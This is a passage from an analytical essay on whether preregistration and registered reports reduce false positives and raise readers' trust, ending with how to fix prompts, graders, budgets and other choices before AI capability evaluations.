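Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations for the drop. The later trials didn't face tougher comparisons, since 64% used a placebo, against 60% of the earlier ones. Missing null results are unlikely to matter much, because trials this large nearly always get published. The later trials did tend to use main outcomes that were harder to improve. By a rough count from the list in the paper, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used an indirect measure such as blood pressure or artery width as the main outcome, but only 4 of the 25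 later ones did. That doesn't explain the drop, though, because among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes or similar events, 7 of 14 earlier trials showed a benefit and 1 of 21 later ones did.

A bigger problem is that every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. By Kaplan and Irvin's dates, 18 of the 25 registered trials had received their first funding before the registry opened. Registration can't have shaped the design of a trial that began in 1991; at most it stopped the researchers from switching outcomes near the end.

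Ordinary care had also improved. Some of the early successes were real, such as beta-blockers after a heart attack, and later treatments had to do better than care that already included them. Kaplan and Irvin accept this as a possible explanation for the fall from 57% to 8%. They add that the institute took a direct role in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had started most of the earlier ones. They say their design doesn't support a causal conclusion. The fall is best treated as an upper limit on the effect of registration, which could be much smaller.

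### Positive results in psychology

Psychologists have compared registered and unregistered studies from the same years, which removes part of the timing problem. They found the largest gap for registered reports. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary articles. The hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

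The 96% is too high to be an unfiltered success rate. Even if every hypothesis in those articles were true and every study had 80% power, which is generous for psychology, only about 80% of the tests would come out positive. Either researchers must have filtered the results through p-hacking or journals must have done so through rejection, and a registered report makes both harder. Scheel and colleagues think this is a plausible explanation of the gap, but not necessarily the only one. Researchers may also choose the format for ideas they doubt, especially when replicating someone else's surprising finding.

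Replication rates suggest that the 44% support rate in registered reports isn't mainly due to odd hypotheses. If 96% of ordinary articles report support for their hypotheses and about half of those findings replicate, then a little under half of ordinary hypotheses would pass an unbiased test, which is close to the rate for registered reports.

Ordinary registration looks much less impressive. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched each of 193 psychology studies that had won a badge or prize for preregistration with an unregistered study on a similar topic from the same year. They excluded registered reports, which two earlier comparisons had mixed with ordinary registered studies, one by Toth and colleagues and the other by Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*. A newer review, *Brain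 Association Studies in 2024*, covers research linking brain measures to psychological traits and counted a study as positive if it reported at least one significant link.

| Comparison | Registered studies included | Positive, registered | Positive, unregistered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both kinds | 48% | 66% |
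| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both kinds | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary registrations only | 69% | 68% |
| *Brain Association Studies in 2024* | Any study that mentioned a preregistration | 81% | 97% |

The first four rows fit the idea that registered reports account for most of the difference, but van den Akker and colleagues' method probably made it harder to find a difference between registered and unregistered studies. For registered studies, they counted only results that matched a registered hypothesis. For the others, they counted nearly everything in the results section, including minor tests that the researchers may never have considered hypotheses. This would lower the unregistered figure, which at 68% is well below most other estimates for ordinary psychology. Their 99% interval for registered studies was also wide, running from about 55% to 79%, so they could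 have missed a moderate reduction in p-hacking.

They also didn't find significantly smaller effects in registered studies, where the median was 0.28, against 0.30 in the others. Schäfer and Schwarz had found a much bigger gap, 0.16 against 0.36, but their articles went back as far as 1912 and they hadn't matched them by topic. Their registered studies also had a median of 267 participants, against 89 for the rest. A large study can detect a small effect that a small study would miss, so some of the gap in effects could come from sample size.

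Van den Akker and colleagues did find that registered studies had a clear advantage in sample size. The median registered study had 216 participants and the median unregistered one had 116. Researchers had done a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants they needed, in 55% of the registered studies and 23% of the others. Many registration forms ask for this calculation, so registering may well have prompted it. But van den Akker and colleagues decline to draw causal conclusions, since careful researchers may be more likely to register.

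Sample size can't explain the gap of 16 percentage points in the brain studies, because the medians were nearly equal, at 95 and 101. But the gap depends on very few studies, since only 26 of the 515 were registered and 5 of those found nothing significant. Registered studies may also report fewer tests, which would give them fewer chances of finding at least one significant link.

*The Uptake of Preregistration*, on sports science, found that registered studies supported fewer of their hypotheses than unregistered ones, a statistically significant but negligible difference. More than two-thirds of the registered studies contained a hypothesis that wasn't in the registration. If that is typical, comparisons like these are better evidence of what registration does in practice than of what it could do if researchers kept to their plans.

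Parapsychology is an unusual test case because most scientists think the effects it studies don't exist. If they are right, every positive result is an error of some kind. Parapsychologists tried a prototype of the registered report long before mainstream psychologists did. Wiseman and Watt (2026) write in *Study preregistration* that those reports contained fewer significant results than ordinary articles. That is what one would expect if the format reduces false positives.

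*Predictive physiological anticipatory activity preceding seemingly unpredictable stimuli* pools studies of whether people's bodies react to a stimulus before it appears. The average effect was 0.31 in 14 registered studies and 0.24 in 22 unregistered ones, with enough overlap that the two may not really differ. If precognition isn't real, something other than flexible analysis produced the registered studies' results, perhaps a flaw in the experiments or unpublished failures, and ordinary registration evidently didn't remove it.

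### Economics trials with and without a plan

Economists separate registration from the detailed analysis plan, so they can compare studies that have a plan with studies that are only registered, which psychologists can't easily do. The American Economic Association's registry requires only a few fields, and about half of those who register attach a plan. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) covers 15,992 test results from 314 articles reporting randomised trials in 15 leading journals between 2018 and 2021. It counts 83 of the articles as preregistered, 44 of them with a plan.

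Their main method was the caliper test, which compares the number of results just above and just below the threshold for statistical significance. A result is significant at the 5% level if its z-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, is above 1.96. That threshold is a convention, so without p-hacking or publication bias, about as many results should fall just below it as just above it. A surplus just above it means that researchers or journals have favoured significant results, but the test can't show which.

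Registration alone made almost no difference. Among the 3,870 results between 1.46 and 2.46, those from registered trials were 2 percentage points less likely to be significant, well within the margin of error of about 5 points. A second method estimated that significant results were 1.65 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones for registered trials, and 1.67 times as likely for unregistered trials. Brodeur and colleagues used a lenient definition of preregistration, counting any trial registered before it ended. Only 29 articles met the stricter standard of registration before the trial began, and their results still bunched above the significance threshold.

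Among registered trials, results near the 5% threshold were about 10 percentage points less likely to be significant if the trial had a pre-analysis plan. The publication ratio was 1.38 with a plan and 2.09 without one. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that registration improves credibility only when it comes with a plan.

This conclusion is less certain than it sounds. The researchers had not planned this part of the analysis in advance and call it exploratory. They found no difference at the 10% threshold. Their comparison was also between two kinds of registered trial and left out unregistered ones. When they included unregistered trials, according to a footnote, trials with a plan were no less likely than unregistered trials to have significant results near the threshold.

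The trials that stand out may be the ones with a registration but no plan, which did worse than unregistered trials on the publication measure (2.09 against 1.67). There are only 39 such articles, so the difference could be chance. It could also reflect which researchers register without a plan. The Association's journals have required field experiments to have a registry number since 2018, and some researchers presumably fill in only the compulsory fields.

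If detail is what helps, specific registrations should also go with less p-hacking than vague ones. Brodeur and colleagues read all 83 registrations and found no evidence of this. They counted "health outcomes" as vague and "incidence of cardiac arrest" as specific. About a third of the results in registered articles were for outcomes that the registration didn't mention, so even a precise list may have constrained only part of the paper. Another reason for the weak findings is that registration had little to fix, because randomised trials in good economics journals show less p-hacking than other kinds of economics research, whether or not they are registered.

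Brodeur and colleagues warn that if journals made plans compulsory, having a plan might no longer be associated with credible results. Klonsky makes a broader version of this argument about psychology. Klonsky argues that hypotheses, p-values and multi-study papers all began as useful tools, but each became distorted once journals treated it as a sign of good science. Klonsky expects badges for registration to be distorted too, and cites an early analysis in which 89% of badge-winning papers had departed from their plans without saying so. The prediction is plausible, but most of the evidence for it is about the older tools.

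Brodeur and colleagues summarise two studies of medical research with different results. Fang and Humphreys compared p-values in medical journals before and after the journals began to require registration, and found no change near the significance thresholds. Oostrom found that registration requirements for drug trials reduced the bias towards the sponsor's product. Oostrom's result is more relevant to a developer testing its own model, because drug sponsors also have a commercial interest in the outcome.

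### How large a bonus to give

Nearly all of these studies measure how often researchers who wanted a positive result got one. The figures below therefore apply to positive findings, such as a claim that a model helps novices. They apply to a claim that a model does not help novices only if registration restrains researchers who want a null result about as well as it restrains those who want a positive one, and nobody has tested that directly.

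About half of the published positive findings in the social sciences replicate, so even odds are a reasonable starting estimate for an unregistered one. Registration alone is not a good reason to raise that estimate. Neither van den Akker and colleagues nor Brodeur and colleagues found evidence that it made inflated results less common, and the Protzko case shows that a claim of preregistration can be false.

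Registered studies tend to be larger, but a reader can see the sample size in the paper and should give credit for it directly. Sample size matters most when the result is null. If the true correlation is 0.2, a study with 116 participants would miss it about 42% of the time, and one with 216 about 16%. A null result therefore favours no effect over a correlation of 0.2 by about 2.3 to 1 in the smaller study and about 6 to 1 in the larger. These ratios are the same whether or not the studies were registered, so a reader who also gave credit for registration would be counting the larger sample twice.

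A detailed plan justifies at most a modest increase in confidence, mainly for results near the significance threshold. If about half the near-threshold results in trials without a plan are significant, a drop of 10 percentage points means that roughly one in five of those significant results would not have appeared under a plan. If all of those were false, removing them would raise a reader's confidence in a significant result from 50% to about 63%. If some were true, the gain would be smaller. The economics data support no increase for results far beyond the threshold, and the comparison with unregistered trials supports none for any result. These findings are averages over plans that nobody vetted, so a reader who checks the plan and finds that it fixed the choices that could have changed the answer has grounds for more confidence, as the previous section explains.

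A positive result from a registered report deserves more weight than one from a study with only a detailed plan. If registered reports detect a true effect 90% of the time and report a false one 5% of the time, a 44% success rate implies that about 46% of the hypotheses were true and about 94% of the positive results were correct. The 5% may be too low, since reviewers can approve a plan that still leaves room for choices. At a false positive rate of 20%, about 70% of the positive results would be correct. That range is wide, but even 70% is higher than the most that a detailed plan supports. Journals also publish registered reports that find nothing, which were more than half of those that Scheel and colleagues counted, so readers can learn from the null results too.

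## Whether readers give more weight to registered studies and replications

The evidence so far gives readers good reason to trust positive results from registered reports more than those from ordinary papers, but little reason to trust a result more just because the study was registered. Three teams have tested whether readers judge results this way, using descriptions of studies that differed only in registration. They found that registration had a small effect at most.

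### Registration on its own

Field, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings*, contacted about 9,000 psychology researchers, of whom 654 completed the survey. Participants read about an invented experiment in which people who took caffeine made more errors on a mental rotation task than people who took a placebo. Some were told that the paper mentioned no earlier sampling plan or design. Others were told that the researcher had publicly posted the hypotheses, sampling plan and analysis plan on the OSF before starting. Others read a description of a registered report that didn't use the name. All participants rated their trust in the results from 1 to 9.

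Afterwards they had to say whether the text had mentioned a plan, and whether the researcher was someone they knew, which Field and colleagues had also varied. About 68% got an answer wrong or hadn't noticed, and the team had committed itself to excluding such people. Of the 216 who had read about an ordinary registration, only 24 remained. The team concluded that it couldn't answer its question. (The study was itself a registered report.)

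At a reviewer's suggestion, Field and colleagues also analysed everyone who had finished. Their Bayesian analysis was ambiguous again, but the averages look more favourable to registration. Trust averaged 4.86 for the study without a plan, 5.33 for the registered study and 5.24 for the registered report. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the gap of 0.48 between the first two has a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 0.8, which would be significant in a conventional test. The Bayesian evidence is weaker because that analysis's default settings also allow for much larger effects. The rough calculation was made after seeing the data and deserves some suspicion, but a small increase in trust seems more likely than none.

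Registration may not explain all of that increase. The comparison version stated that the paper mentioned no plan, which real papers seldom do, so readers may have lowered their trust in that study rather than raised it in the registered one. Some may also have given credit for using the OSF, which people associate with sharing data. Readers also trusted the registered report no more than the ordinary registration, although it deserved more trust.

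Van den Akker, who led the comparison of badge-winning psychology studies described earlier, found even less in a larger experiment with Wicherts and other colleagues, reported in *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?* (2023). They asked 1,334 researchers to imagine a theory that had a 50% chance of being true after one successful experiment, then showed them the results of four replications, of which none, some or all were statistically significant. Half the researchers read that the replications were typical for psychology, and the other half read that the replicators had preregistered the design and analysis of every one and kept to their plans.

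Registration changed belief in the theory by 0.02 on a log-odds scale, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.13. For someone whose belief was near 50%, that is a change of half a percentage point, and the top of the interval is about three points.

A reader who worried about p-hacking should have responded much more strongly. Each replication had a stated power of 50% and a stated false positive rate of 5%, so if two of the four were significant, Bayes' rule raises the theory's probability from 50% to 97%. If a reader instead thinks p-hacking in typical studies raises the false positive rate to 30% and the chance of detecting a true effect to 65%, the same results raise it only to 54%. For this reader, a registration that ruled out p-hacking would add 43 percentage points to the theory's probability.

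Some participants evidently did worry. Those who said they had considered the possibility of p-hacking were lower by 0.31 on the same scale, which would take someone from 50% to about 42%. Nobody assigned them to be suspicious, so they may have been more sceptical people in general. But registration hardly reduced the suspicion: 34% considered p-hacking when the replications were registered, against 38% when they weren't. Even if suspicion does lower belief by 0.31, a drop of four percentage points in the number of suspicious readers would raise average belief by only about 0.013. That is close to the 0.02 that van den Akker and colleagues found. (The drop itself is uncertain. Their significance test seems to count each person's answer several times, and a gap of this size could easily be chance if each answer counts once.)

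In the newest experiment, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026, *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*) asked people to imagine they were jurors in invented court cases. In each case, a lawyer argued that a witness's memory was unreliable and cited a study in support. The summary of the study either said it was preregistered or did not mention preregistration, and the sample was either about 10 people or about 1,000. Participants rated their confidence in the findings out of 100.

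Among 91 people with doctorates, average confidence was 57.9 for registered studies and 55.0 for the others. The data were inconclusive, favouring no effect by less than 3 to 1. Among 89 people without doctorates, the averages were almost identical, and the data favoured no effect by about 12 to 1. A hundredfold increase in sample size raised confidence from 43 to 70 among those with doctorates and from 53 to 68 among the rest. Wiechert and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in sample size is extreme, so the comparison somewhat overstates the effect of sample size. But it shows that participants were reading the summaries and could respond to a sign of quality.

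| Experiment | Readers | What the comparison group read | Effect of registration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Field and colleagues, nobody excluded | 446 psychology researchers | The paper mentions no plan | +0.5 on a scale of 1 to 9 |
| van den Akker and colleagues | 1,334 psychology researchers | The studies are typical | About +0.5 percentage points, starting from 50% |
| Wiechert and colleagues | 91 people with doctorates | Nothing about registration | +2.9 out of 100 |
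| Wiechert and colleagues | 89 people without doctorates | Nothing about registration | 0.0 out of 100 |

The largest effect comes from the experiment that told the comparison group that a plan was missing. With only three experiments, this could be a coincidence, but it would make sense if people notice being told that a plan is missing more than they notice a plan that isn't emphasized.

### Open data, badges and other cues

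Several experiments have found that open science in general raises trust, but none tested registration separately, so they don't show whether registration alone has this effect.

*Trusting on the Shoulders of Open Giants?* (Song, Markowitz and Taylor, 2022) reports the most consistent results. Its three experiments, with 2,214 people in total, showed readers article abstracts that did or did not describe open-science practices. In all three, readers rated the open studies as more credible and trustworthy. In the experiment on communication scholars, the effect was pronounced only among those early in their careers. As Wiechert and colleagues point out, the descriptions bundled registration with open data and open materials. Readers could have been responding to any of these, or to a general impression that the team was careful.

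Some journals print small symbols called badges on papers whose authors followed a particular practice. In *Do Open-Science Badges Increase Trust in Scientists Among Undergraduates, Scientists, and the Public?* (Schneider, Rosman and colleagues, 2022), student teachers and social scientists trusted researchers more when their papers had badges. Among members of the public, the results didn't support an advantage for papers with badges over papers with no badges at all. The study also included papers marked with the badges they had failed to earn, so badges may work partly by exposing the papers without them. A poster on the first of these experiments, *(Re)Building Trust?* (2020), lists badges for open data, analysis scripts and materials, but none for registration.

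Rosman, Bosnjak and colleagues (2022), in *Open science and public trust in science*, also left out registration and studied open materials, data and code. In their survey of Germans, 74% said they trust findings more when researchers publish the underlying data, according to ZBW's *Open Science and the trust of the public in science*. The team then ran an experiment in which 588 other people read invented abstracts, and the effects on trust were less consistent. A later review, *The societal impact of Open Science*, calls them inconclusive. People who say openness matters to them don't necessarily trust a particular study more because it is open.

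Journalists seem to prefer registered studies. In *Can Results-Blind Selection Improve Science Communication?*, 413 journalists, editors, and journalism lecturers and students read summaries of real psychology studies and were more interested in reporting the preregistered ones, whether or not the summary included the results. But the preregistered studies were all registered reports, which other readers in earlier research had judged more rigorous than the ordinary articles used for comparison, so the journalists may have been responding to better studies rather than to the mention of registration. Their greater interest in reporting these studies also doesn't show that they believed them more.

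Telling the public about reforms to a whole field doesn't reliably increase trust either. *No harm in being self-corrective* describes an earlier study in which information about registration, open data and open materials had no effect on laypeople's trust in psychology. In another study, people trusted psychology less after learning about proposed reforms. One suggested explanation is that they were unpleasantly surprised that psychologists weren't already following these practices.

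People tend to trust privately funded research less than publicly funded research, which matters for companies that test their own products. Song and colleagues and Rosman and colleagues each tested whether open-science practices make up for this lower trust, and neither team found evidence that they do. Registration might work better than open data because it restricts the choices that a funder could influence, but neither team tested that.

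### How beliefs move after a replication

In some ways, readers respond much more strongly to replications than to registrations. One might expect this because a replication adds new data, whereas a registration describes how researchers did a study.

In *The role of replication studies in ecology*, a survey of ecologists, 43% said an effect must be successfully replicated before they believe or trust it, 11% said it need not be, and the rest answered "maybe". When asked what else makes a finding believable, 242 of 395 mentioned the study's design. Only 68 mentioned open-science practices, about as many as mentioned reputation.

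A study's label alone has a modest effect on readers' confidence. In a second experiment, Wiechert and colleagues described studies as original research, replications or meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Average confidence among people with doctorates was 57 for original studies, 62 for replications and 64 for meta-analyses. People without doctorates didn't distinguish between them. The advantage of about five points for replications over original studies is close to the three points for registration in the other experiment, so people with doctorates may treat replication and registration more alike than the headline findings suggest.

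McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, studied how 1,096 psychologists changed their beliefs in response to actual replication results. The psychologists first read summaries of published studies that other teams were about to replicate. For each study, they estimated the size of the effect and the probability that it was more than trivial. Between 12 and 18 months later, they read the replication results and gave new estimates. McDiarmid turned each person's first answers into a prior, used Bayes' rule to update it with the replication results, and compared the outcome with the person's new estimates.

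The psychologists changed their confidence substantially in the right direction, but not by enough, both when the replication should have raised it and when it should have lowered it. Stubbornness doesn't seem to explain the shortfall. In the journal version of the study, they changed their confidence about as much as they had predicted before seeing any results. They didn't become more critical of a replication when doing so would have protected their existing view, and those with a personal stake in a finding were no more resistant to changing their minds. Those with more intellectual humility changed their confidence slightly more.

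Whether the psychologists changed their beliefs too little depends on how much they should have trusted the replications. The Bayesian calculation takes the results at face value, but a psychologist who thinks a replication tested a slightly different effect, perhaps because it used different participants or another language, has reason to change their beliefs less. Still, these replications were about as trustworthy as any in psychology, because they came from large projects in which many laboratories followed a preregistered plan. If readers discount even these, we shouldn't expect an ordinary registration to persuade them of much.

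Another project followed 214 scientists who were helping to run one or more of six multi-laboratory replications. They stated their beliefs before collecting data, after seeing their own laboratory's results, and again after seeing the results from all the laboratories. They changed their beliefs too much in response to the results. Their belief in the hypothesis fell sharply when a result wasn't statistically significant, and was little influenced by the size of the measured effect.

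Van den Akker and colleagues' experiment helps explain how people can change their beliefs too little in one setting and too much in another. With 50% power and a 5% false positive rate, a significant replication favours the theory by 10 to 1. A nonsignificant one counts against it by only 1.9 to 1, because half of such studies would miss a true effect. One success and three failures therefore favour the theory slightly and should raise belief from 50% to 59%, but the psychologists in the experiment lowered theirs to 34%.

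| Significant replications | Bayes' rule | Average of 50% and the share that were significant | Psychologists' average belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 4 | 7% | 25% | 24% |
| 1 of 4 | 59% | 38% | 34% |
| 2 of 4 | 97% | 50% | 47% |
| 3 of 4 | Over 99% | 63% | 61% |
| 4 of 4 | Over 99% | 75% | 71% |

The rule in the third column is one of the simple ones that van den Akker and colleagues tested, and it fits the averages closely. When they classified individuals by the rule that fitted best, 32% appeared to average their prior with the share of significant results, and another 24% took that share as their belief. About 2% used Bayes' rule. Someone who counts successes and failures equally will give too little weight to a strong success and too much to a weak failure. A reader of AI evaluations would make the equivalent mistake by letting a few negative results from insensitive tests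 cancel out one clear demonstration that a model has a capability.

The psychologists did distinguish between kinds of replication. Their belief was up to six points higher after a successful direct replication, which copies the original method, than after a successful conceptual replication, which tests the theory in another way. Van den Akker and colleagues had expected the opposite. The direct replication was always listed first, though, which may have given it extra influence.

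### Why registration has so little effect

Some readers don't notice that a study was registered. In Field and colleagues' survey, one sentence described the plan, followed by a long account of the caffeine experiment. Their pilot study used only a few simple paragraphs and some box plots, and it found very strong evidence that registration raises trust. Participants in the pilot asked for something more realistic, but making the description more like a real paper probably made the registration easier to miss or forget. Among people who passed the checks in the main study, the registered version scored about 0.8 higher than the version without a plan, compared with 0.5 among all participants. That fits the explanation, but the 0.8 figure comes from 24 people, and those who notice a registration may be the ones who already care about it.

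Inattention can't be the whole explanation, because van den Akker and colleagues' materials had much less to distract readers. Readers saw a description of some simple results and a statement that the researchers had registered all the replications and followed the plans, but the readers' belief in the results still didn't change.

Lack of knowledge about registration probably matters for the general public. Wiechert and colleagues tried to prevent this problem with a glossary that explained registration, and participants couldn't continue until they had answered questions about it correctly. But the explanation came at the start, among other terms and well before the court cases. In an Austrian survey of 276 people, *Trust in (open) science* (2025), a short introduction to open science also failed to make people trust open studies more. The more successful experiments tended to put the explanation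 beside what it explained. In two of Song and colleagues' three experiments, definitions came immediately before the research, and the badges had speech bubbles. Explaining next to a result what the registration stopped the researchers from doing might therefore work better than general education. Nobody seems to have tried this with registration alone.

Lack of knowledge is a less likely explanation for psychologists, and few of them reject registration outright. When Field and colleagues asked for opinions of registration and registered reports, respondents called them great or useful in 263 of 545 answers, and only 8 people thought they were bad. But Field and colleagues concluded that over half had some reservations, and a few respondents wrote that registration suits straightforward experiments or focused questions.

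Researchers may doubt that registration prevents p-hacking in practice. Van den Akker and colleagues explain their result this way, and it would account for why a third of participants still considered p-hacking after reading that the replicators had followed their plans. The doubt is reasonable, since Field and colleagues mention a review of 27 registered studies in which none had kept completely to its plan. But the explanation remains a guess, because none of the three experiments varied whether an independent person had compared the paper with the plan. If it is correct, evidence that someone had made the comparison should raise belief more than the word "preregistered" does.

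The simple counting rules could also explain why readers give registration little weight, even if they notice and trust it. The main thing registration can change is the false positive rate, and someone who forms a belief by counting significant results never uses that rate. They can still easily use sample size as a sign of quality, because a bigger number looks better even to people who have never calculated a study's power. This would also explain how a psychologist can approve of registration and still ignore it when judging a result. An evaluator could avoid the problem by stating the error rate itself, or how the result should change a reader's confidence, instead of leaving readers to work it out from the registration.

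Readers respond weakly to ordinary registrations, which is not much of a mistake given the record of those registrations. Wiechert and colleagues suggest that readers may be right to ignore a signal that doesn't reliably go with quality. But readers are mistaken to respond as weakly to registered reports, which participants in Field and colleagues' study trusted no more than ordinary registrations. They are also mistaken to give a plan little weight when they can check that it ruled out choices the researchers would otherwise have had.

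### Whether more confidence changes decisions

A signal that raises confidence in a study may not affect what people do. Wiechert and colleagues also asked their mock jurors to rate the suspect's guilt out of 100. Every cited study cast doubt on testimony against the suspect, so people who trusted the study more should have been less inclined to convict. Registration, replication and sample size made no clear difference to these ratings, although a larger sample had raised confidence by up to 27 points. The average rating was between 45 and 50 in all four groups of participants, and people who were more confident in the research were not noticeably less likely to think the suspect guilty.

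The participants may have reasoned, sensibly, that a study showing that leading questions often distort memory doesn't show that they distorted this witness's memory. The experiment was also artificial, because nothing depended on the verdict, the participants didn't discuss it, and they had no other evidence to weigh the research against. Wiechert and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence about real trials.

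But earlier research they cite found a similar gap between how lawyers and jurors judged evidence and how they acted on it. In one study, lawyers rated an expert's work lower when it relied on a less reliable test, but they were no more likely to challenge the evidence. Judges' decisions on whether to admit it didn't change either. In another study, training made jurors better at telling good forensic testimony from bad, but their verdicts didn't change.

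If nobody has said how much confidence a safety decision requires, an official might trust a registered AI evaluation that finds no problem more than an unregistered one, but approve the model in both cases. This gap between trust and decisions should be smaller where the evaluation is about the particular model under review, since the official doesn't have to infer anything from a general tendency, and where a rule sets in advance how strong the evidence must be.

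### Readers of AI evaluations

No published experiment seems to have tested whether readers believe an AI evaluation more when it is registered. The closest evidence is how forecasters responded to Active Site's preregistered biology trial, but it can't show how much registration affected their response because they were all judging a registered study.

The experiments in psychology are an imperfect guide. Their participants spent a few minutes on invented studies, and most had no reason to suspect the researchers of any motive beyond the usual wish to publish. A regulator or safety researcher reading a developer's report that its model is safe may have days to study it, may know the tests well, and has an obvious reason to be suspicious. These differences give registration more chance to matter. However, open-science practices did not make up for private funding in either experiment that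 tested this, and readers have far more to read in a system card than in Field and colleagues' caffeine study.

Researchers could test the relevant readers with a simple experiment. They would give officials, forecasters and safety staff the same test result indicating that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and vary at random whether the developer had registered the test and whether an outsider had confirmed that the developer followed the plan. Participants would estimate the probability that the model has the capability and say whether they would approve its release. The main difficulty would be recruiting enough participants. If registration has about as large an effect as in Field and colleagues' full data, a quarter of a standard deviation, the experiment would need roughly 230 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

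## Which choices to fix before an AI evaluation is run

A registration deserves weight only if it fixes the choices that could have changed the result. In a psychology experiment, most of those choices concern the participants and the statistics. Evaluators of an AI system also choose the model version, the prompt, the tools and the grader, and they can often try another combination within minutes.

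Vaccaro's simulation of anchoring, mentioned in the first section, gives some idea of how far such choices can move a result. Vaccaro combined nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers, which made 2,430 versions of the experiment. Each version produced an anchoring index, which is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if estimates move towards it. The index is usually between 0.3 and 0.6 for people, but for the models it ranged from strongly negative to more than 1. A researcher could pick one model from each family, report that all three show human-like anchoring, and seem to have carried out a robustness check.

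Some of this spread doesn't reflect opportunities for p-hacking. A normal study would average over several questions, and a difference in anchoring between models would be a finding about those models. Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and takes no position on whether language models anchor. Still, a result from any one of the 2,430 versions would be very weak evidence about the rest.

Vaccaro thinks ordinary benchmarks leave less room than this because the questions and the metric are already fixed. That is probably right, but plenty of room remains. Reuel and colleagues found that three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. In 94 of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same model on the same metric, the scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold. These gaps can arise without cheating, but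 they suggest how much an evaluator who wanted a particular score could gain. Tests of dangerous capabilities often leave even more room because they also use custom prompts and tools.

### Nine choices that can move a score

A model's name often isn't enough to identify the **model version**. Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organizations may have tested different models. Companies also update models without changing the name. A developer testing its own model has more versions to choose from, such as early and late checkpoints, and versions with and without training to refuse harmful requests.

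The prompt and tools are among the choices to fix, because small changes in wording can change a model's answers a lot, and access to a search engine or a place to run code may turn a failure into a success. A developer that wants a low score can stop improving the prompt early rather than write a bad one on purpose.

**Computing budget.** Evaluators limit how many tokens (pieces of text) a model may produce, how many steps an agent may take, or how long it may run. An agent that runs out of budget halfway through a task gets the same final score as one that couldn't do the task. Readers can rarely tell which happened, since 95.6% of the results that Reuel and colleagues collected were reported without the token limit. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider reported a score, the developers gave none of the basic settings.

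**Number of attempts.** A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten has an average score of 10%, but about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Either number can be the right measure, depending on whether the user can tell which attempts succeeded. An attacker can see whether an exploit works and try again, so the chance of at least one success matters. A novice who gets ten different answers about a failed cell culture may have no way to tell which is correct, so the average is more informative.

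**Refusals.** A model that refuses 60 of 200 questions and gets 91 of the other 140 right scores 45.5% if refusals count as wrong and 65% if they are left out. The first figure reflects both the model's ability and its willingness to answer. The second overstates its ability if the refused questions were harder than the rest.

**Grader.** Evaluators often use another language model to grade long answers. Vaccaro notes that these graders can be biased, can be affected by the order of the answers, and can change between versions. Human graders need a rubric, and a rubric that requires every step to be right will give lower scores than one that gives partial credit.

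**Task selection.** Most benchmarks contain some faulty questions, and removing them is reasonable, but searching for them only among the model's right answers or only among its wrong ones biases the score. If a model gets 100 of 200 questions right and the evaluators then discard 20 of those 100 as ambiguous, its score falls from 50% to 44%. Discarding questions it got wrong would raise the score.

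**Summary statistic.** *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier project that used one dataset to predict how far social media posts would spread. A model predicting whether a post would get at least 10 re-posts was right nearly 100% of the time. When the task was to predict the number of re-posts, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. Very few posts reach 10 re-posts, so a model can be almost perfect at the first task by nearly always answering "no".

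Even if each of these nine choices (counting prompt and tools separately) had only two options, an evaluator could pick from 512 versions of the evaluation.

### Vaccaro's template

Vaccaro wrote a registration template for behavioural experiments on AI agents, and most of it also applies to capability tests. Researchers record the exact version of each model, the sampling settings, and the limits on tokens, time and retries. They add the date of access for models used over the internet, and for downloadable models they give a hash of the file and state whether they have compressed the weights. They include every prompt in full, because a paraphrase could hide an important detail. If a language model does the grading, they also register its version, its prompt, and how they will handle graders that disagree or refuse.

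Researchers also say which analyses are confirmatory, meaning that they test a hypothesis stated in advance, and which are exploratory. Confirmatory analyses need a main outcome, a statistical test and a threshold. Exploratory analyses can take any form, as long as the paper labels them as exploratory. If the researchers plan to check their result on several prompts or models, they list them all beforehand and report them all afterwards. Vaccaro points out that a result that holds on all three models tested is much better evidence than one that holds on three of six when the paper doesn't mention the other three.

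Researchers guard against pre-hacking by stating how many prompts they tried in pilot tests, on which models, and whether the results influenced their hypotheses. Trying 15 prompts before choosing one is often part of normal test design.

Researchers can't fix every choice at the start, so Vaccaro allows staged designs, in which they write rules in advance for changing the plan. For example, they might commit to giving the model 500 more tokens of context if its accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, and to switching to harder questions from a reserve list if it is above 90%. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the rule for low scores matters more. A developer hoping to show that its model is safe has no reason to try harder after a low score, so the plan should require another attempt.

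### Keeping tuning apart from testing

Evaluators need to experiment to elicit a capability well. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* covers how to adjust prompts, settings and scoring so that a test measures capabilities fairly, and how to record what the evaluators used. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify when evaluators should stop adjusting. Readers can't tell from a record of the final settings whether the evaluators stopped because the model was performing as well as it could or because they liked the score.

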